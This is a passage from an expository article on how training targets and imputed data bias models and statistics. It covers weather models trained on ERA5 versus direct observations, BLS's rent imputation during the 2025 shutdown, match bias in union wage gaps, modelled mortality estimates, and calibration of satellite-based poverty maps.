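Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues tested HealDA on data from 2022. Its analyses differed from ERA5 about twice as much as ECMWF's operational analyses did for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern. Near the ground, the two differences were much closer in size. Existing AI models lost less than a day of lead time when they started from HealDA instead of ERA5. An ensemble of FourCastNet 3 forecasts started from HealDA trailed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by less than 24 hours. HealDA makes an analysis in under a second on one graphics processor, while ECMWF's ensemble of analyses takes about an hour on roughly 1,800 computer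 nodes.

Accounts of another such system, Aardvark Weather, disagree about its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) groups it with systems trained only on observations. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on an ECMWF system, says that Aardvark's developers pretrained it on ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on gridded observations.

Aardvark's design fits the second account. An encoder turns observations into a gridded analysis, a processor moves this analysis forward in time, and a decoder converts the result into forecasts for individual stations. The encoder and processor need something like ERA5 for their training targets because no network of instruments supplies complete grids. The decoder can learn from station readings.

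Almeida and colleagues turned Aardvark into an ensemble by adding random variation to the encoder and the processor and fine-tuning both on CRPS. The average forecast improved by 11 per cent. The new ensemble's CRPS was still 71 per cent higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble after one day, and 9 to 17 per cent higher after ten. The encoder receives no aircraft or radio-occultation data, so a poor starting analysis probably accounts for much of the gap.

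### Reanalysis and observations in one target

Other developers keep the reanalysis as a training target but add observations as a second one. In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a data assimilation network together with a forecasting network. The assimilation network combines a six-hour forecast from the forecasting network with data from satellites, radio occultation, balloons, land stations, ships and buoys. The loss is the absolute difference from ERA5 plus the absolute difference from ground, sea and balloon readings, weighted by latitude.

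Using absolute error matters when the two targets disagree. Suppose ERA5 always gives 19 °C for a cell and a station in it always reads 22 °C. With squared error, the best prediction is a weighted average of the two. With absolute error, it is whichever value has the larger weight, so even a small change in the weights can switch the prediction from 19 to 22 °C. Random scatter in the data makes this switch more gradual. Where there are no stations, only ERA5 contributes to the loss, although the network may apply corrections it learned elsewhere.

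FuXiWeather2 ran from July 2023 to June 2024 without any external analysis. Xu and colleagues found that its analyses were more accurate than ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses near the surface and in the lower atmosphere. Its forecasts beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecasts on 91 per cent of the evaluated metrics.

WeatherNext 3 takes as input two analyses six hours apart and twelve hourly satellite images. It learns to predict ERA5 for 1959–2015 and ECMWF's operational analyses and very short forecasts from 2016 onwards. It also learns to predict satellite images later than those in its input, rain estimates, tropical cyclone records, and temperature and dew point at weather stations. The training objective is CRPS, calculated separately for each variable, place and time. The station output can forecast for any location, given the location's altitude and whether it is on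 land or at sea.

Rasp and colleagues withheld 5 per cent of the land stations from training and tested the model on data from 2024. At short lead times, the station output's error for two-metre temperature at withheld airport stations, measured by CRPS, was up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble and up to 30 per cent lower than that of the previous WeatherNext model.

The simplest way to mix observations with analyses is to replace a single variable. Google's NeuralGCM combines a physics-based solver for large-scale air flow with learned components. Yuval and colleagues trained it to produce satellite-based rain instead of ERA5's, so *Learning from nature* (2025) classes their work as a combination of observations and analyses. The same substitution turned ECMWF's AIFS into Laxmi.

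### Systems without a reanalysis target

ECMWF's GraphDOP learns only to predict observations. It takes all the observations from a 12-hour window as input and predicts those of the next window. The observations include satellite radiances and readings from stations and balloons. The loss is squared error, with a fixed weight for each instrument and satellite channel. The first version trained on data from 2004 to 2021 and used 2022 for validation.

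In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared an improved version of GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model for June 2022, using direct measurements as the reference. GraphDOP's error for two-metre temperature in the northern extratropics started at 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the physics-based model at the same resolution. Its advantage lasted until day four of the forecast for temperature and until day ten for ten-metre wind.

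Higher in the atmosphere, GraphDOP and the physics-based model were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of suitable observations, such as snow measurements. A summer month in the original model's validation year is a fairly favourable test.

*DAWP* (Gong, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses only satellite observations. One network, trained to reconstruct observations hidden from it, fills the gaps between satellite passes. A second network then learns to forecast the completed images. For one microwave channel, DAWP's average error 24 to 36 hours ahead was 25 per cent lower than that of the best rival observation-trained system and 43 per cent lower than that of simply repeating the last completed image. These comparisons did not include an operational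 weather forecast.

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft trained without any output from a physics-based weather model. An analysis network combines satellite images, radar and station readings, and learns to match the station readings. The researchers then use it to produce a complete historical record on a five-kilometre grid. A forecast network, which also receives weather-balloon data and measurements from polar-orbiting satellites, learns to predict this record up to 18 hours ahead.

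Over the United States, ObsCast had lower errors in near-surface temperature, humidity and wind than NOAA's three-kilometre HRRR model and two global physics-based models. The main exception was temperature at stations, where HRRR was slightly better beyond 14 hours. ObsCast also forecast rain better for the first four to eight hours. Its errors grew along the Canadian border because it has no continuous information about weather entering from outside. Training the same system for Europe gave similar gains near the surface.

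ObsCast's forecast network is trained to predict model-derived data rather than direct observations. The data comes from a learned analysis network instead of a physical model. An error in the analysis network can pass into the forecast network, just as an error in ERA5 passes into GraphCast.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, argue that even observation-driven forecasting relies on products that incorporate physical modelling. How much it relies on them varies considerably.

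| System | What models still contribute to training |
|---|---|
| HealDA | ERA5 is the only target |
| Aardvark Weather | ERA5 for pretraining |
| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 is part of the target, and physical models simulate past data for newer satellite instruments |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analyses are inputs and the main targets |
| GraphDOP | ERA5's forecasts help to reject gross errors in some observations |
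| DAWP | A learned model fills gaps in the satellite images |
| ObsCast | A learned model produces the forecast network's targets |

GraphDOP's developers were unusually careful about model-derived data in their training set. They left out winds inferred from moving clouds, because estimating the clouds' height usually requires a physics-based forecast. They also prepared the satellite data both with and without ECMWF's bias corrections to study the difference.

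### Separating the target from everything else

A system trained on observations may score well for other reasons. GraphDOP, AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model differ in their inputs and resolution as well as in what they learn. FuXiWeather2 used five years of training data, while WeatherNext 3 used more than sixty. A system may also do better because it uses satellite data that conventional data assimilation discards, whatever it is trained to predict.

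Station tests can also favour systems trained on stations, just as ERA5 tests favour systems trained on ERA5. A thermometer beside a runway may always read higher than one in the fields around it. A network trained on the runway thermometer can learn that difference, while a physics-based model predicts the average for the whole grid cell. Learning the difference is useful to someone at the runway but does not make the wider map more accurate.

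Zhao, Xiang and colleagues compared ObsCast's analyses with RTMA, an American analysis designed to fit station observations closely. The table gives ObsCast's reduction in root-mean-square error relative to RTMA.

| Variable | At stations used in training | At withheld stations |
|---|---|---|
| Two-metre temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

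At the withheld stations, ObsCast lost about half of its advantage in temperature and wind and most of its advantage in dew point, but it kept its advantage in humidity. RTMA may have used readings from those stations, in which case the right-hand column understates ObsCast's advantage.

WeatherNext 3 allows a more controlled comparison because one model produces both a gridded forecast trained on analyses and a station forecast trained on readings. At withheld stations, the station forecast had the lower temperature error, even after the researchers adjusted the gridded temperatures for altitude. The two forecasts share their inputs and most of the network, so the different training targets probably account for a good part of the difference in error. But the station forecast also uses finer geographical information and had its own final training stage, which may explain some of the difference.

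A cleaner test would train two copies of the same network with the same inputs and geographical information, one to predict station readings and the other to predict ERA5 values interpolated to the same stations and hours. Scoring both at withheld stations would isolate the effect of the training target.

Microsoft's earlier work shows why developers often prefer an analysis as a training target even when they have plenty of stations. *OMG-HD* (Zhao, Bian and colleagues, 2024) describes ObsCast's predecessor, which took in only observations but was trained against RTMA, an analysis that depends on a physics-based forecast. The team had more than 18,000 American stations but chose RTMA because it greatly increased the number and variety of targets. ObsCast replaced RTMA with its own analysis network but still needed complete maps.

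### What a reanalysis provides

A reanalysis has a value for every place, height and hour, including many where nobody took a measurement. Its physical model also keeps the variables roughly consistent with one another, so that winds fit the pressure pattern. Station readings have gaps, no physical model keeps them consistent, and the instruments change over the years.

The station data used to train WeatherNext 3 did not form complete fields. For 2024, it included about 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 others, mostly in Europe and North America. The model's station output developed strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas, where it had few or no readings to learn from. Rasp and colleagues greatly reduced these biases by creating "pseudo-stations" at 2,000 random locations every hour, using temperatures and dew points from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data.

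The pseudo-stations did not worsen the scores at withheld stations, but those scores had barely reflected the original problem, because a random sample of stations comes mostly from well-observed regions. Where there are no instruments, developers can usually judge a bias only against an analysis, so the correction may introduce ERA5's own errors. A prediction tied to a physical model is still likely to be more accurate there than an unconstrained extrapolation from airports on another continent.

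A developer could also weight each source by its expected error at each location, as data assimilation does. Huang and colleagues include a related approach in their comparison, in which a generative model first learns from ERA5 what weather maps look like and then adjusts its maps to fit station readings.

ECMWF's prototype reanalysis, AIFS-DOP, was trained on observations and shows that a network can learn some physical consistency without ERA5. It estimates the state of the atmosphere from the preceding 30 hours of observations, according to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*. Meteorological Technology International reported that it reproduced storm tracks, El Niño and the balance between wind and pressure, and that its upper-level wind errors were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. Humidity was too high in dry regions such as the poles, hurricanes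 were too weak, and small-scale motion was weaker than in ERA5. The grid spacing is about 112 kilometres, which at least partly explains the weak hurricanes.

Training on reanalyses also appears to give models some unrealistic behaviour. Beucler and colleagues note that in models trained this way, tiny changes to the initial state may not grow as they would in the real atmosphere. They attribute this partly to the analyses and to how centres estimate the initial state.

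### Current use and ERA6

Models trained mainly on analyses remain the standard in operational forecasting. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since 25 February 2025. It introduced a second version of its ensemble in May 2026. In an April 2026 presentation, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues noted that AIFS still cannot run without conventional data assimilation. They described a purely observation-based system as an ambition and said ECMWF had not yet decided its final form.

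WeatherNext 3, which uses mixed training, runs operationally and issues a new forecast every hour. From 1 July to 11 August 2026, its upper-air errors in the first week of each forecast were about 10 per cent lower than the AIFS ensemble's. Rasp and colleagues scored each system against its own starting analysis, so this comparison has the weakness described above, although both analyses came from the same raw data. WeatherNext 3 also had clearly lower temperature and humidity errors at stations it had not trained on.

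ECMWF expects ERA5 and its successor, ERA6, to remain the foundation for training AI models, and observation-trained reanalyses to complement them. It has begun producing ERA6, which will cover more than 75 years. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues write in an ECMWF newsletter that the first part, from 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027. *The ERA6 Reanalysis* (Bell, Hersbach and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes in ERA6, including a finer grid, more rescued and reprocessed observations, and improvements to the stratosphere, tropical cyclones and two-metre temperature, the variable with the recurring error over Ethiopia.

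Developers who retrain on ERA6 will inherit different, presumably smaller errors. They will also be able to train the same architecture on ERA5 and ERA6 over the same years and score the two versions at the same stations. ERA5.1 allowed such a comparison for only seven years of stratospheric data.

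## Imputed prices, wages and country statistics

Statistical agencies often record which values they filled in, so analysts can compare results with and without them. In US wage data, such comparisons show that imputation hides about a quarter of the pay difference between union members and other workers. The cases below show bias in published data and in regressions fitted to them. A forecasting or language model could learn the same biases, but none of these cases tested this by training one with and without the imputed values.

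### The missing rents of October 2025

A lapse in funding shut down much of the US federal government from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the consumer price index, collected no survey prices for October. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, its system normally fills in a missing price using the price changes of similar items in the same month. If no prices were collected for similar items, it repeats the last collected price, as it did for every surveyed item in October.

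For most goods and services, BLS reused September's prices for October. It then compared the prices it collected in November with these copies, so the one-month change for November included two months of inflation and the index returned to the right level. In cities where BLS collects prices only in even months, the copies came from August and the correction did not come until December.

Rents took until April 2026 to recover, because BLS divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each one only twice a year. It surveys one of these panels in April and October. Every month, BLS divides the current rents of that month's panel by the same panel's rents six months earlier. It takes the sixth root of this ratio to get the average monthly change, then multiplies the previous month's index by it.

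Suppose rents rise steadily by 0.25 per cent a month, and ignore BLS's adjustment for the ageing of buildings:

1. In October, BLS copies the panel's April rents. The six-month change is zero, so the index stays at its September level instead of rising by 0.25 per cent.
2. From November to March, the other five panels show the correct increase of 0.25 per cent a month, but BLS applies it to an index that is 0.25 per cent too low. Rent inflation over twelve months appears to be 2.8 per cent instead of 3.0.
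3. In April, BLS surveys the missing panel again and compares its rents with the copied October ones, which are really a year old. It still takes the sixth root, although the change now covers twelve months, so the index rises by 0.5 per cent in one month and returns to the right level.

The published rent index followed this pattern, staying unchanged in October and rising by 0.49 per cent in April. In *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026), Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS recalculated the index with four other methods, one of them in two versions. The last column of the table covers owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

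| How October was filled in | Rent change in October | Rent inflation over 12 months, March 2026 | Owners' equivalent rent, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April rents repeated (published) | 0% | 2.56% | 3.09% |
| November's change | 0.24% | 2.81% | 3.44% |
| Average of September's and November's changes | 0.26% | 2.83% | 3.37% |
| Average change in this panel since April 2021 | 0.44% | 3.01% | 3.52% |
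| Random rise, fall or no change for each home, based on its history | 0.49% | 3.06% | 3.57% |
| The same, adjusted for ageing buildings | 0.53% | 3.11% | 3.69% |

By these estimates, published rent inflation was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points too low from October to March. The lower estimates rely on neighbouring months, when rents were rising slowly, and the higher ones rely on several years when rents rose faster.

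By April 2026, all versions of the rent index were between 445.02 and 445.10. Bowman and Brown conclude that the error disappeared once BLS surveyed the panel again, as it had predicted. But the agreement cannot show which method came closest to the true October rents, because the imputed value cancels out. If the panel's rents were A in April 2025 and A′ in April 2026, and O is any value imputed for October, the two monthly steps combine to

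(O/A)^(1/6) × (A′/O)^(1/6) = (A′/A)^(1/6).

The combined rise was 0.49 per cent. If the October rise was 0.53 per cent, the panel's rents must have fallen slightly over the following six months. An October rise of about 0.25 per cent would leave a similar rise for April. This slightly favours the lower estimates, although rents do not have to rise evenly through the year.

BLS says it repeated old rents, despite the likely error, because the rule was already part of its tested and documented system. A new method would have required a public comment period and delayed the index further, and a last-minute change could have looked like manipulation.

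BLS did not publish October figures for most series. Its tables and data service show a dash with a footnote about the lapse in funding, so a developer can easily leave October out of a training set. But the distorted rent figures are those from November to April, which BLS calculated from newly collected rents, and the October footnote does not identify them. For seasonal adjustment, BLS used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes as the October value, so October had different imputed values for different purposes.

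The fault would barely affect a model trained on a long history of monthly rent changes. If one April in twenty is 0.24 percentage points too high, the expected shift in the April forecast is about 0.01 points. The risk is greater for someone who uses the latest twelve-month figure, or for a model that gives recent months most of the weight.

### Prices filled in from other areas or items

BLS also imputes some prices in ordinary months. Home-cell imputation uses prices collected for the same item in the same area, as BLS's *Imputation* explains. Different-cell imputation uses prices from other areas or items. The different-cell share of imputed prices rose from 9 per cent in February 2025 to 32 per cent in July and 36 per cent in August, the highest in data going back to 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025).

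The increase came before the shutdown and has lasted. According to BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent*, the different-cell share was 39 per cent in June 2026 and 38 per cent in October 2026. Home-cell imputation made up the rest. The table has only dashes for October 2025, when BLS repeated all its survey prices.

These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices in the index. If BLS imputed a tenth of all prices, a different-cell share of 39 per cent would be 3.9 per cent of the total. The rise from 9 to 36 per cent does not mean that four times as many prices came from elsewhere, because the total number of imputed prices may also have changed.

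Different-cell imputation can understate local differences. Suppose an item's price rises 1 percentage point more in one city than in the rest of the country, and BLS fills in a fifth of the city's prices using changes from elsewhere. The measured difference is 0.8 percentage points. Users cannot correct for this because the published shares do not identify the affected cities or items.

### Match bias in wages

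Imputation has weakened estimates of the union pay gap in the same way. Many of these estimates come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. Macpherson and Hirsch (2021) report in *Five Decades of Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps* that roughly a third of the workers asked about their weekly earnings do not answer. The Census Bureau replaces each missing answer with the earnings of a donor, a worker who did answer.

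Bollinger and Hirsch (2010), in *Is Earnings Nonresponse Ignorable?*, describe how the bureau chooses donors. From 1998 to 2002, it sorted workers into 14,976 cells, one for every combination of gender, age group, race, education, occupation, working hours and whether the worker received tips, commissions or overtime. Each cell stored the earnings of the last person in it who had answered. When a worker did not answer, the bureau used the amount stored in that worker's cell, which could be months or years old. Union membership was not among the criteria, so most union members who did not answer were assigned a non-member's wage.

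Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, derived the size of the resulting error, which they call match bias. Let Γ be the true pay gap, Ω_u and Ω_n the shares of union and non-union workers with imputed wages, and ρ_u and ρ_n the shares of their donors who belong to a union. If no other characteristics are involved, the estimated gap is too small by

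B = [(1 − ρ_u) Ω_u + ρ_n Ω_n] Γ.

The bracket adds the share of union members with a non-union donor to the share of non-members with a union donor. If both groups have the same share of imputed wages, Ω, and are equally likely to get a union donor, the formula reduces to B = ΩΓ, so the gap shrinks by the share of wages that are imputed.

Suppose non-union workers earn 20 dollars an hour and comparable union members earn 24, a gap of 20 per cent. In each group, 30 per cent do not report their wages, and the missing values are filled in with the wages of donors, a tenth of whom are union members. The average donor earns 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 20, or 20.40 dollars. In the completed data, union members earn an average of 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 20.40, or 22.92 dollars, and non-members earn 20.12 dollars. The measured gap is 2.80 dollars, or about 14 per cent.

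The private-sector estimates for 2001 are almost the same as in this example. *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch, 2003) reports a gap of 0.13 log points, or about 14 per cent, with the imputed wages included. Correcting for match bias raised it to 0.18, or about 20 per cent.

Separate estimates for respondents and non-respondents suggest the same cause. *Trouble in the Tails?* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier results for men, in which the gap was 0.191 log points among those who reported their earnings and 0.024 among those with imputed earnings. Among all men it was 0.142, about a quarter less than among respondents.

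Imputation also distorts wages when the bureau matches a characteristic only roughly. Because the bureau groups workers by education and age, imputed wages vary too little within each group and jump at the boundaries, according to Bollinger and Hirsch's *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey* (2006). When the bureau imputes a wage for someone with a GED, an alternative to the US high-school diploma, it usually uses the earnings of someone with a regular diploma or some college education, which makes a GED look more valuable than it is. A flexible learning algorithm could learn the jumps between groups as features of the labour market, although they come from the bureau's categories.

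Observed answers contain errors too. Hirsch estimates that if 2 per cent of workers report their union status wrongly, correcting for this raises the 2001 gap further, from 0.18 to 0.24 log points. Such a small error rate matters because few private-sector workers belong to a union. If 9 per cent are recorded as members, and 2 per cent of both members and non-members are misreported, about a fifth of the recorded members are not members. This correction is less certain than the one for match bias, because the error rate is an assumption based mainly on one small study from 1977.

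### Dropping the imputed wages

The survey's files contain allocation flags that mark imputed earnings, so analysts can drop these cases and largely avoid match bias. This worked less well when the flags were missing or wrong. The files left unreported earnings blank before 1979 but contained imputed values from that year on, and the labour economist H. Gregg Lewis unknowingly included these values in his 1979 estimate. Macpherson and Hirsch say this led him to understate the union gap substantially, and Lewis himself doubted the result.

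Imputation may not explain the whole drop in the union premium in 1979. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density, and Employment* gives estimates of the adjusted premium for private-sector workers outside agriculture, and these estimates are meant to exclude imputed earnings. The premium still falls from 23.6 per cent in 1978 to 17.4 per cent in 1979, before rising to 26.6 per cent in 1983. Some imputed values may have remained in the 1979 data, or something else may have changed.

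From 1989 to 1993, the flags identified only about a fifth of imputed earnings. Hirsch and Schumacher found the others by checking whether the survey's unedited earnings field was blank. For 1994 and most of 1995, there were no valid flags and no other way to identify imputed earnings. Unionstats' *Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps* therefore keeps everyone in the sample for those two years and corrects the estimates afterwards. Macpherson and Hirsch base this correction on the bias they measured in 1996 and 1997, when working flags let them calculate the union wage gap with and without imputed earnings.

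Dropping the imputed cases reduces the sample by about 30 per cent. Most of the lost precision was spurious, since imputed wages add no information. The more serious problem is that people who did not report their wages may differ from those who did.

Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues tested this by linking the survey's annual supplement for 2005 to 2010 to Social Security earnings records, which also cover people who had not answered. Non-response was highest among people with very low or very high earnings. A sample of respondents alone therefore has too few of both and understates earnings inequality. Average earnings and most regression coefficients changed little, so dropping imputed cases is reasonable for estimating the union gap but worse for studying poverty or inequality.

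Analysts can also give more weight to respondents who resemble the people who did not answer, or impute the wages again using union status as one of the criteria. Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues review work in which these methods gave results very similar to dropping the imputed cases. All of them assume that workers with the same recorded characteristics have similar earnings whether or not they answer, but the Social Security records show that this is not true of the highest and lowest earners. The Social Security Administration (SSA, 2024) describes later research recommending that analysts replace survey earnings with administrative records where they can link the two.

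A developer could also use the flags to train one wage model on all cases and another only on reported wages, then score both against the Social Security records.

### A mortality estimate and its labels

Country health statistics can pass through several organisations before a researcher uses them, and their labels can change on the way. In *Empiricism in non-communicable disease mortality measurement for the Asia-Pacific*, Rao and Kelly (2020) traced one such statistic, the probability of dying between the ages of 30 and 70 from cardiovascular disease, cancer, diabetes or chronic respiratory disease. The United Nations uses it to monitor one of its Sustainable Development Goals.

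For many countries, the numbers came from models built by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The World Health Organization (WHO) adjusted them with its own disease models and published the results. The UN Statistics Division copied the results into its database, and the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, UNESCAP, used that database for a 2020 progress report. The estimates did not change after WHO published them, but each organisation described the underlying data differently.

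| Source | Nepal | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| IHME's score for cause-of-death data, out of 100 | 0 | 81 |
| WHO's technical report | IHME's model with WHO adjustments | Usable national death records |
| WHO's *World Health Statistics* | No primary data | Primary data less than four years old |
| UN Statistics Division | Modelled | Adjusted |
| UNESCAP | Sufficient | Sufficient |

Rao and Kelly's comparison covers 45 countries. UNESCAP rated the data as sufficient for all of them, although WHO's statistical report listed 18 as having no primary data. WHO had started from national death records for only nine.

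UNESCAP defined "sufficient" as at least two data points between 2000 and 2016. It did not publish the years it had counted for each country. The most likely explanation is that it counted modelled values as data points, since the UN database had a complete series for every country. UNESCAP would have avoided the mistake if it had used the Statistics Division's label, "modelled".

The mistake matters most for trends. The estimate for men in Afghanistan fell by 13 per cent between 2000 and 2016, although the country had no national data on causes of death. *Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) points out that in such cases the trend comes entirely from the model's assumptions. A learner trained on the series would treat the fall as evidence about Afghanistan.

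Estimates based on national data can also differ. Rao and Kelly calculated the same statistic from IHME's figures for three countries where WHO had used national death records. IHME's result was about 6 per cent higher than WHO's for Fiji and Uzbekistan and about 6 per cent lower for Kyrgyzstan, although both organisations had used essentially the same records.

### Finding the model's own assumptions

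Researchers often use country statistics to study what makes people healthier, for example whether mortality falls as incomes rise. If an agency used income to estimate mortality, the answer is partly circular. *Temporal Models for Demographic and Global Health Outcomes in Multiple Populations* gives the equation that IHME's Global Burden of Disease study used for child mortality. Its three predictors are income, women's years of education and the death rate from HIV among young children, and their coefficients are the same for every country and year.

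Estimates of maternal mortality have the same problem. The World Bank notes that the modelled estimates use national income per person. A description of the indicator on DataHub, a site that hosts copies of public datasets, also lists fertility and the presence of skilled birth attendants as inputs.

Suppose maternal mortality falls by 30 per cent for each doubling of income in 100 countries with good records. In 100 countries without records it actually falls by only 10 per cent, but the agency estimates their mortality using the relationship from the first group. A regression on all 200 countries then gives a fall of 30 per cent. The correct figure would be about 21 per cent if both groups have the same average and spread of income. The regression also looks more precise than it should, because half of its data points lie exactly on the agency's formula.

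If the relationship is the same in both groups, the estimate is correct and only its precision is overstated, but nobody can check from the completed dataset whether it is the same. The problem is also smaller where a country has its own data, because the Global Burden of Disease model then moves its estimates from the common equation towards those data.

The opposite error occurs when the model omits a cause of better health. If a new clinic programme halves maternal deaths in a country without records, but leaves income, fertility and birth attendance unchanged, the modelled figure does not fall. A regression would then understate the programme's effect, as happened with the union gap. AbouZahr and colleagues warn against using predicted values to monitor progress because such values cannot show the effect of a recent policy or a sudden crisis.

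### The case for modelled estimates and the GATHER rules

AbouZahr and colleagues nevertheless defend modelled estimates. Governments and donors need recent figures that are comparable between countries, and raw national data often are not. Countries use different definitions, miss some deaths and record many causes wrongly. An international agency can correct known errors, such as the under-reporting of maternal deaths, and is less exposed to political pressure than a national ministry. Modelling is also much cheaper than setting up a system to register deaths.

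*Improving reporting of health estimates* (Stevens, Hogan and Boerma, 2016) reports that WHO had data for less than three-quarters of countries on more than half of 35 health indicators, and for less than 40 per cent of countries on four of them. Leaving out every country without data would remove many of the poorest ones, which could bias a regression.

Reported data can also be very poor. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, an otherwise critical article, cites a study of Nigerian maternal health records in which two reporting systems agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. A model that combines several sources may well be more accurate than either system.

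Rao and Kelly object mainly to how agencies present the estimates. They also argue that a steady supply of complete figures distracts countries from collecting real ones. WHO's statistical yearbook, published until 1998, printed uncertain figures in italics and left a blank where it had no acceptable data. AbouZahr and colleagues note that by 2016 its successor had few blanks and no longer used italics to mark uncertain figures. WHO has since used colours to show data availability for some estimates, but AbouZahr and colleagues consider this far from enough.

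In 2016, a working group convened by WHO published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), which set 18 requirements for studies that publish such estimates. Producers must describe every data source, including its year, population and method of measurement, and release the input data in a format computers can easily read. They must also explain each step of the analysis, state how others can obtain the code, give a range of uncertainty and discuss the assumptions that affect the results.

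A study can meet all of these requirements and still produce poor estimates. Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues stress in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* that compliance shows only that users have the information they need to judge an estimate. None of the 18 items requires a label on each published value showing whether it is based on data from that country and year, but a developer can add these labels by comparing the estimates with the released input data. For Nepal's mortality series, that comparison would show that none of the values is based on national cause-of-death data.

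## Machine-made poverty maps used as data

Researchers can also estimate wealth from satellite images in places without survey data. As with imputed country statistics, they fit a model where data exist and apply it elsewhere. Surveys are costly and infrequent, and often sparsest where poverty is worst, as Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Poverty Mapping*. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that agencies have used satellite-based maps to choose areas for assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

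### How a wealth map is made

The ground truth for most African maps comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme funded by the US aid agency USAID. Interviewers visit 20 to 30 households in each survey cluster, roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and record whether each household has assets such as a television, a car or a flush toilet. The International Wealth Index turns the answers into a score from 0 (none of the listed assets) to 100 (all of them). The model learns to predict each cluster's average score.

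*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, by Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, used about 69,000 clusters. The surveys they list cover 38 African countries, although their text gives the number as 30. They matched each cluster with a satellite image of the surrounding square, 6.72 kilometres on a side, and trained a neural network to predict the wealth score by minimising squared error. The trained network can score any other square on the continent.

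The clusters were divided at random into five equal parts. In each run, three parts trained the network, one was used for calibration, and the fifth represented places without a survey. Rotating the parts gave every cluster a prediction from a network that had not trained on it.

### The size of the shrinkage

The networks explained 74 to 76 per cent of the variance in wealth at the held-back clusters. Their predictions still varied less than measured wealth, as one would expect from the variance calculation for imputed wages. For each additional point of measured wealth, the prediction rose by only 0.79 points on average.

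The mean score across all clusters is about 33. With a slope of 0.79, poor villages that actually score 13 get an average prediction of about 17, and rich towns that score 53 get about 49. The map therefore reduces the gap between them from 40 points to 32.

The estimated effect of an aid programme can shrink by the same factor as the wage gap between two groups. If a programme raises wealth by 5 points, the map may show a rise of only about 4 (0.79 × 5).

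### Linear calibration and Tweedie's correction

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud wanted a map that many research teams could use without each collecting new survey data, an aim they call "one map, many trials". They tested two corrections that need only the original survey data.

Linear calibration assumes that the average prediction is a straight-line function of the true value Y, kY + m. The map's producers estimate k and m on the calibration clusters, and users replace each prediction Ŷ with (Ŷ − m)/k. With k = 0.79, this stretches every distance from the mean by a factor of 1/0.79, or about 1.27.

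Tweedie's correction instead uses the shape of the distribution. It assumes that a place's true wealth Y is its prediction Ŷ plus a normally distributed error, which has variance σ² and is unrelated to Ŷ. Among places whose true wealth is 60, some had a prediction of 50 (an error of +10) and others had a prediction of 70 (an error of −10). These two errors are equally common, but many more places have a prediction of 50 than of 70, because rich places are rare. The average prediction for places whose true wealth is 60 is therefore below 60.

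How far below depends on how steeply the number of places falls as wealth rises. If p_Y is the density of true wealth, Tweedie's formula, which dates from 1956, gives

E[Ŷ | Y = y] = y + σ² · d/dy log p_Y(y).

The derivative of the logarithm is the proportional change in density per point of wealth. Suppose wealth is normally distributed with a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 19.1, and the predictions explain 75 per cent of its variance. Then σ², the unexplained variance, is about 91. At a score of 60 the density falls by about 7.4 per cent per point, so the average prediction there is 60 − 91 × 0.074, or about 53.

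A user of the map sees only predictions, so the correction has to work from their density, p_Ŷ. Adding independent errors to the predictions produces the distribution of true wealth. It follows that the slope of log p_Y at y equals the average slope of log p_Ŷ among the places whose true wealth is y. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives

y = E[Ŷ − σ² · d/dŷ log p_Ŷ(Ŷ) | Y = y].

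The expression inside the brackets is the corrected value. The correction raises predictions above a peak in the distribution, where the slope is negative, lowers those below a peak, and leaves those at the peak unchanged. In the normal example, it multiplies every prediction's distance from the mean by 1.33, which turns the average prediction of 53 back into 60. In a distribution with several peaks, the adjustment differs from place to place, which linear calibration cannot do.

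Like Lee and Chen's stretched wage predictions, the corrected values are right on average at each level of wealth but can be worse guesses for individual villages.

### Results for regions and aid projects

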